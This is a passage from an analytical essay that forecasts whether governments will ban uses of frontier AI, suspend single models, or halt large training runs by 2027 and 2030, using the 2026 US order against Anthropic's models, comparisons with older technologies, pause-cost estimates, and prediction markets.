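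This was the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls it the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. That is true only of worldwide suspensions, since Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT had already cut off users there.

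The order is hard to code because it fits three levels. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's withdrawal letter, which confirmed that "a license is no longer required" to export the models. On paper, the order therefore created a licence requirement (level 2), but it worked as a ban for foreign nationals (level 3) and in effect suspended two products (level 4). Level 4 seems the fairest choice because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no practical way to obey it while keeping the models available.

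It is less clear that public alarm caused the order. Mythos had been in the news since April, but the immediate trigger was a technical report that reached officials three days after Fable's release. Otherwise, the case closely resembles the grounding of the 737 MAX and the brief national blocks on chatbots.

### Is the United States licensing models?

OpenAI's next release suggests that the order affected more than one company. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, which it said the government had requested. The government had approved each of the roughly 20 companies that got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July, after more testing by the Commerce Department. OpenAI had agreed to the delay but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, DW reports.

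A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", but a White House official denied it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026). A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was also choosing which companies could use new frontier models early, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

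The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

Critics with different politics say the result amounts to a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary order as involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center, which is close to the Democrats, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It wants Congress to grant that power, subject to disclosure and court review, and regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts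 to do so.

The argument that OpenAI waited because of an implied threat is persuasive, as it is for "voluntary" product recalls. OpenAI had just seen the government remove a competitor's best product without warning. But no rule required OpenAI to wait, so the 13-day delay counts as a voluntary pause. Coding it by its effect would make it a level 2 approval, which still would not count as a restriction.

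### The autumn of 2026

President Trump's public statements on AI were inconsistent after the summer's incidents. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump had not specified what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

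In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). These remarks deserve little weight in a forecast, in either direction, because the administration's stated policy was a poor guide to what it did. It had forbidden mandatory preclearance ten days before its order against Anthropic.

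Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more consistent but proposed nothing binding. In a speech on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). If governments adopted the compact and made it binding, most of it would be at level 1 or 2.

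Only one of the autumn's proposals, a lawsuit by campaigners, could produce a level 5 restriction. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). A court order would count as a binding government act, as did the Dutch ruling that stopped the SyRI welfare system. But that ruling concerned one government database, while a California court would have to apply a consumer protection law to an entire industry.

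In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. AI models had been finding weaknesses in it for months. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

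On 5 December the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards, but did not announce a pause. The reported request was not an order, so it does not count as a restriction, and any pause that followed would count as voluntary.

### The tally so far

| Alarm | Strongest binding response by early December 2026 | Level |
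|---|---|---|
| March 2023: GPT-4 and the pause letter | EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 |
| October 2025: superintelligence statement | None | – |
| April 2026: Mythos's hacking abilities | US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 4 |
| July 2026: models entering real systems | None | – |

Of the four alarms, one led to rules at levels 1 and 2, one led to a restriction at levels 3 to 5, and two had produced no binding response. Those two were 14 months and 5 months old, so they are open cases. The table omits the state laws because legislators had begun work on them before the alarms that might seem to have prompted them.

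If government acts are counted instead, six of the seven binding acts described here were at level 1 or 2, and one, the order against Anthropic, was at level 4. Including Italy's suspension of ChatGPT would make two restrictions in eight acts. These totals leave out the EU's ban on nudification apps and the local pauses on data centres, which did not limit what a company could train. One could also reasonably treat everything since 2023 as a single alarm, which has led to a product suspension but not a halt.

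How much such a short record should change a forecast depends on the outcome being forecast. Suppose that in March 2023 a forecaster gave equal weight to two possible annual probabilities of a halt, 2% and 20%, which average 11%. The chance of no halt in 3.7 years was 93% at the lower rate and 44% at the higher one. The absence of a halt is therefore evidence for the lower rate, and the forecaster's average falls to 8%. If the two starting rates had been 1% and 5%, the average would fall only from 3% to 2.8%.

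Unlike a halt, the suspension of a frontier model did happen in this period. The chance of at least one suspension was 7% at an annual rate of 2%, and 56% at an annual rate of 20%. If the two rates are again treated as equally likely at the start, the suspension raises the average from 11% to 18%. This single event changes the suspension forecast more than almost four years without a halt change the halt forecast.

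Both calculations assume that the hazard stayed constant, which is doubtful. The models of 2023 could not do what worried officials about Mythos, so the years before April 2026 may be weak evidence of how governments treat models that can. The evidence since then covers eight months under one US administration, with one suspension and no halt.

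## How the forecast for frontier AI changes with the comparison chosen

One suspension in under four years is too little to forecast from, so any estimate for frontier AI has to rely heavily on older technologies. Writers who have made such estimates disagree about which technologies to use.

### Which technologies does AI resemble?

The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. He writes in *The Coming Wave* that for such technologies "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all three eventually had to adopt the new technologies.

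Harrison replies that a technology can spread in the long run and still be held back for a while. This reply is decisive for a forecast that ends in 2030. Japan's three centuries of isolation were a failure by Suleyman's standard, but a forecast that the restriction would last at least four years would have been correct.

Harrison also thinks general-purpose technologies are the wrong comparison, because a good comparison should match frontier AI in who drives the technology and why people oppose it. Individual tinkerers developed the telephone and the printing press, whereas a handful of very rich companies are building frontier AI amid competition between the United States and China. Many opponents of frontier AI fear a future catastrophe, which makes them more like campaigners against nuclear weapons than like the Luddites, who feared for their jobs.

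These criteria are sensible, but they don't all support the same forecast. A government can easily find a handful of companies, but those companies can afford to resist restrictions.

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger compares AI with single industries that regulation has stifled. He suggests that someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a war or a police state. Instead, safety rules made reactors uneconomic while other industries kept growing. Heninger concedes in a footnote that the dates are unfair, because utilities finished many plants they had already begun. Still, the comparison shows that one field can halt without disrupting everything else.

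Heninger thinks AI could go the same way. At several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, and large training runs are expensive and easy to track. Heninger adds that effective bans on frightening technologies happen only through concerted effort. Like AI Impacts' other cases, Heninger's examples don't show how often governments restrict a technology. But they suggest that licence conditions could make training too expensive, an outcome that a forecast of bans would miss.

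In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) worries that a temporary pause would never end. Some moratoriums, such as the 2014 pause on risky pathogen research, ended quickly, while others, such as the bans on human cloning, became permanent law. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could impose such a pause openly, keep extending a short one, or write rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Extending a short pause seems natural to Barnett because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. If companies had to prove safety before a pause could end, six months would not be enough, and decades might not be either.

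Two of Barnett's examples are weaker than they look. Germany's three-month suspension in 2011 did turn into a phase-out, but Germany already had an earlier phase-out law to revive. The 1958 pause on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, before the 1963 treaty replaced it. Barnett's estimate also sets no date by which the restrictions would begin, so it isn't directly comparable to a forecast for 2030.

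A short pause might have lasting effects for another reason. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investors are easily frightened and that restarting would be difficult once the current momentum was gone. Such a slump would count as a commercial failure, not as part of the restriction.

### Does the question have a reference class at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI is unlike anything that has happened, so forecasters have no reference class for it. They call the difference from other forecasts "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, and past car accidents are a good enough guide for insurers. Political events are harder to forecast. They quote the forecasting researcher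 Philip Tetlock on "Grexit", the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions.

As a forecasting problem, a government order against an AI company is much more like Grexit than extinction. Legislatures, regulators and courts would make the decision, and they have dealt with frightened voters and rich industries many times. Forecasters can also check predictions about regulation within a few years, which they can't do for extinction. So the objection mostly fails here, although choosing the reference class still takes judgement.

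If governments would halt training only after an AI disaster, the forecast depends on the chance of that disaster, and past cases are a poor guide to it. Forecasts of very small probabilities are also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. On a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts before the better one could be 95% sure of coming out ahead. So no forecaster's track record can show whether the chance of a halt by the end of 2027 is 1% or 0.1%.

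### How frontier AI scores on each feature

A single model and a whole industry differ on the features that seemed to matter in older cases. The entries below are judgements as of December 2026.

| Feature | Suspending one model | Halting large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing event | Yes: models broke into real systems | Not yet: no accident with many victims |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | High | High |
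| Public opinion and protest | Few polls ask about this | About half of US adults favour a pause |
| Standing authority | Yes: export controls, used once | No explicit power |
| Substitute | Yes: competing models | Partial: existing models |
| Large losses | Mostly one company's | Chipmakers, cloud companies and their investors |
| Strategic rivalry | Weak: other US models stay available | Strong: China could catch up |
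| Expert agreement on danger | Depends on the model | Experts disagree |

Nearly every entry favours suspending one model at least as much as halting training. The clearest difference is in standing authority, and the White House does not seem to be seeking a power to halt training. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes an "Accord on Super Intelligence" between the administration and six frontier developers. Under this plan, the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Such self-regulation is not a restriction and could weaken the case for one.

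The AI industry is less hostile to restriction than most industries in the earlier cases were. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, the subject of the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). DuPont also came to support limits on CFCs, but it expected to sell the replacements. An AI company that slows down has nothing comparable to sell, and may want a government to make its competitors slow down too.

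China is the strongest reason to doubt a long halt. According to Oscar, forecasters on the Swift Centre's panel disagreed about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and about whether the two countries might make a deal. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%.

### What a pause might cost

Economic dependence needs a separate estimate because a halt would affect far more people than the developers. *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), by an investor worried about their own holdings, models in detail a scenario in which an international agency limits all data centres above a certain power for two years from the start of 2028. In this scenario, spending on training falls by 90% and AI progress slows to a fifth of its previous speed.

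In the central estimate, the S&P 500 index of large US companies immediately falls by 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6% a year later.

| Sector | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laboratories | 69% | 64% |
| Semiconductors | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Largest cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | 12% | 0.6% |

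The immediate fall ranges from 18.9% to 35.9%, depending on how central AI is to economic growth and how much of its value depends on new training runs. The fall is only slightly larger for a four-year pause (29.6%) than for a one-year pause (27.5%), mainly because of the model's assumption that regulation would also slow AI progress after the pause.

The percentages depend on bold assumptions about a world without a pause, in which AI revenue grows from $350 billion in 2025 to $200 trillion in 2040 and investors in 2028 already expect economic growth to reach 30% a year. If investors expected less growth, a pause would lower share prices less. So part of the $20 trillion loss is gains that investors have not yet made.

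Even a tenth of that sum would far exceed the €73 billion in extra profits that German energy companies stood to gain from running their reactors longer. According to *Financial costs of an AI pause*, the economic damage would create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause. Voters worried about their jobs would push for a strong pause, and the investor does not predict which side would win. Companies outside AI might not resist for long, since in the model they recover nearly all their losses within a year. But pension savers would immediately notice the stock market falling by a quarter, and a politician planning a halt would know that beforehand.

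The forecast below makes no numerical adjustment for large losses, because the ratio from the twelve alarms is too unreliable. But the direction of the effect is probably right, which is a reason to treat the figures for a halt as slightly too high.

### The counts behind the forecast

The forecast covers only the US federal government, which has authority over most of the leading developers. It starts in early December 2026, about 1.1 years before the end of 2027 and 4.1 years before the end of 2030. Only new acts count, so the June order against Fable 5 does not.

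| Class | Ban on some uses | Suspension of one product | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products under a regulator | 3 of 7 US alarms | 3 of 222 new US medicines, over about 11 years | 0 of 7 US alarms |
| Nuclear power after an accident | 0 of 43 governments | 3 of 43 governments | 5 of 43 governments |
| Early-stage biology | 1 of 5 US alarms | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Weapons | 1 of 4 US alarms | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
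| Digital technologies | 0 of 5 US alarms | 1 of 27 EU governments, over about 4 years | 0 of 5 US alarms |

The nuclear counts cover two years after Fukushima, and the counts of US alarms cover ten years.

US regulators banned three of the seven products in the product alarms (CFC spray cans, the flame retardant Tris and lawn darts). They did not ban the other four (leaded petrol, saccharin, nitrites and Alar) within ten years. Asbestos is not included because its alarm has no clear starting date.

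Stopping new nuclear reactors is the closest match in nuclear power to halting AI training. Germany, Italy, Belgium, Switzerland and China all did that, at least for a time. Germany, Japan and Taiwan closed or idled existing reactors, or decided to, which resembles withdrawing a model.

The five biology alarms are recombinant DNA, IVF, cloning, stem cells and edited embryos. Only the bar on pregnancies with edited embryos counts as a restriction here, since limits on federal research money are excluded because companies pay for frontier AI training themselves. The weapons alarms are atmospheric nuclear tests, landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons. The United States accepted a treaty only on atmospheric nuclear tests.

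The digital alarms are mobile phones, violent video games, children's use of social networks, facial recognition and data centres. The last two are less than ten years old, so their counts of zero could still change. The list leaves out TikTok, which Congress acted against in 2024 because of its Chinese ownership. Including it would change the count for digital products from none to one in six, which shows how much a single case can affect such short lists. The one case in the 1 in 27 figure is Italy's order against ChatGPT.

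Turning these counts into probabilities takes four judgements:

- The yearly hazard stays constant.
- Where a count is zero, the chance before any case was 5%, which gives 1/(n+20) after n cases without a restriction.
- A medicine that alarms the public has a 10% chance of withdrawal over 11 years, and about five AI models at a time are comparably alarming.
- The chance of an AI accident as frightening as Fukushima is 10% a year, and a government that responds does so before the deadline.

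If frontier AI follows early-stage biology, where one in five alarms led to a ban within ten years, the chance of a ban within 4.1 years is 1 − 0.8^(4.1/10), or 8.7%. A forecast modelled on nuclear power starts with the chance of an accident. At 10% a year, that chance is 1 − 0.9^4.1, or 35%, by the end of 2030, and multiplying it by 5/43 gives a 4.1% chance of a halt.

### The forecast

A "J" marks figures that depend on one of the last three judgements as well as on the counts.

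| Class or weighting | Ban on some uses, by end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | Suspension of one model, by end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | Halt to training above a threshold, by end of 2027 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products under a regulator | 6% | 21% | 5% J | 18% J | 0.4% J | 1.5% J |
| Nuclear power after an accident | 0.2% J | 0.6% J | 0.8% J | 2.4% J | 1.3% J | 4.1% J |
| Early-stage biology | 2.4% | 8.7% | 0.4% J | 1.7% J | 0.4% J | 1.7% J |
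| Weapons | 3.1% | 11% | 0.5% J | 1.7% J | 0.5% J | 1.7% J |
| Digital technologies | 0.4% J | 1.7% J | 1.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% J | 1.7% J |
| Equal weights | 2.4% | 8.5% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Weights of 50, 20, 5, 5 and 20% | 3.4% | 12% | 3.0% | 10% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Weights of 5, 10, 5, 40 and 40% | 1.9% | 6.6% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

The weights follow the order of the classes and are judgements. Someone who thinks export controls have made AI models a regulated product might give products half the weight. Someone who thinks rivalry with China and commercial dependence matter most might give weapons and digital technologies 40% each.

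For a ban on some uses of frontier AI, the estimates for 2030 range from 0.6% to 21%, depending on the comparison class. The highest estimate comes from seven well-known product scares, so it is probably too high even for products.

The estimates for a halt vary much less, staying at about 2% by 2030 whichever weights one uses. This agreement is misleading because four of the five classes contain no halt, so their figures mostly repeat the 5% starting assumption. Laplace's rule, which in effect starts from 50%, would raise the equally weighted estimate from 2.1% to 5.6%, a bigger change than any reweighting of the classes produces.

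The nuclear estimate for a halt by 2030 also depends on the assumed risk of an accident. The estimate is 4.1% if that risk is 10% a year, 1.4% if it is 3%, and 9% if it is 30%. If such an accident happened tomorrow, the estimate would be 12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Much smaller disasters can also lead to a halt, as when regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes killed 346 people. If only a catastrophe could lead to a halt, these low estimates would mean that the nuclear comparison adds almost nothing to the forecast.

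Frontier AI's own record suggests a far higher probability of a model suspension than any of the older classes does. The earlier calculation started from equally likely yearly rates of 2% and 20%. Carried forward from the June suspension, it gives a 20% chance of another US suspension by the end of 2027 and 54% by the end of 2030, while the equally weighted classes give 1.6% and 5.5%. The gap is so large because most of the older cases involve technologies that no official could switch off within days.

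Neither set of numbers is enough alone, because the higher one rests on a single event under a single administration, and the lower one doesn't account for this administration having already done it once. Averaging them gives 11% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2030. I lean towards the higher figures because officials still have the legal power they used in June.

### One government or any government

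The chance that one named government restricts frontier AI can be a small fraction of the chance that at least one government does. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of restricting it each year. Within four years, the chance that one named government does so is 1 − 0.98^4, or 8%. If 20 governments decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^80, or 80%.

Governments' decisions are correlated because they watch the same accidents, read the same intelligence reports and deal with the same few companies. They also copy one another, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX and when they followed Australia's social media law. To add a shared shock to the example, suppose that one year in 25 brings an event so alarming that each government has a 40% chance of acting, while in other years the chance is about 0.4%. The average is still 2% a year, so the named government's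 8% does not change, but the chance that at least one of the 20 acts falls from 80% to 39%. If 19 of them acted only after the twentieth did, it would be 8%.

Forecasting whether any government will suspend a chatbot hardly requires a model. Governments blocked or suspended well-known chatbots in 2023, 2025 and 2026, so another case somewhere by the end of 2027 is more likely than not.

Within the United States, the forecast also depends on whether state restrictions count. Oscar reports that the Swift Centre's forecasters thought state governments were more likely than Washington to try to slow AI down, but less able to delay it for long. Federal action would need the president's support or two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Jurkovic, who wants a pause, recommends lobbying California for a law or an executive order, and would turn to Washington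 only after an incident about ten times as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face.

The word "pause" also causes confusion. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) summarises a debate whose participants could not agree on what it meant. Nobody argued for the six-month stop by companies that the 2023 open letter had requested. Some wanted a stop timed for just before AI became dangerous, which a leading company could carry out alone. Others wanted a stop that lasted until a regulator was ready, or a total stop. Only a binding halt by a government belongs in the last two columns of the forecast.

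### What markets and expert forecasters expect

In March 2026, the price on Manifold implied a 23% chance of an international moratorium before 2034. If the chance per year is constant, that means about 13% by the end of 2030. This is six times the 2.1% in the table, although an international moratorium should be harder to achieve than a halt by the United States alone. The market's terms are also demanding, because the measure must be binding or enforced, and a ban limited to narrow applications such as autonomous weapons does not qualify. If it is unclear whether governments intend to enforce the measure, the market resolves "no" by default.

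Few people trade on this question, and individuals can move such markets, so the price is weak evidence. *Financial costs of an AI pause* is by an investor who considers a pause more likely than most people do and who reported "modestly bidding up" four Manifold markets on the subject. One of them is on whether an international pause on large training runs will be in effect on 1 January 2028. It stood at 5% in early 2025, according to the related questions listed with *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. A pause that began and ended in 2027 would not count.

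In August 2025, Metaculus gave a 10% chance that the US government would have formal veto power over frontier AI deployment before 2028. The June order against Fable 5 used export controls, which are not a formal veto over deployment, so a forecaster could have foreseen the order and still expected this question to resolve "no".

The Swift Centre's panel was the most recent and gave the highest estimates for government action. Its forecasters estimated the chance that US government action would delay the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Oscar reports that four forecasters gave a 25–30% chance of a delay of at least one month, and another four gave 55–70%. The forecasters who gave the lower estimates tended to expect such AI sooner, which would leave governments less time to act.

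Those figures are not directly comparable with the table's, because the panel's question has no calendar deadline and a slow licensing process (level 2) could cause a month's delay without any restriction. Some forecasters thought that existing voluntary measures might already have delayed this kind of AI by a month. They expected longer delays to require government intervention, which they thought was more likely after a catastrophe caused by AI. Someone using the nuclear comparison would reason in much the same way.

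Prices on pauses by companies vary even more:

- In June 2026 a market listed in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gave 13% for a pause by xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI before 2027. A pause in "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons would count, however small.
- On 10 October 2026 traders on Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

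A pause by AI companies might make a government halt less urgent, or it might make one easier to impose, since the companies would already have stopped.

Better forecasts may soon be easy to get. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and complains that prediction market outcomes often depend on technicalities in the resolution criteria. It is still uncertain whether AI can make conditional forecasts equally well. Those forecasts are the most needed here because the chance of a halt depends heavily on what the US government would do after a serious AI accident.
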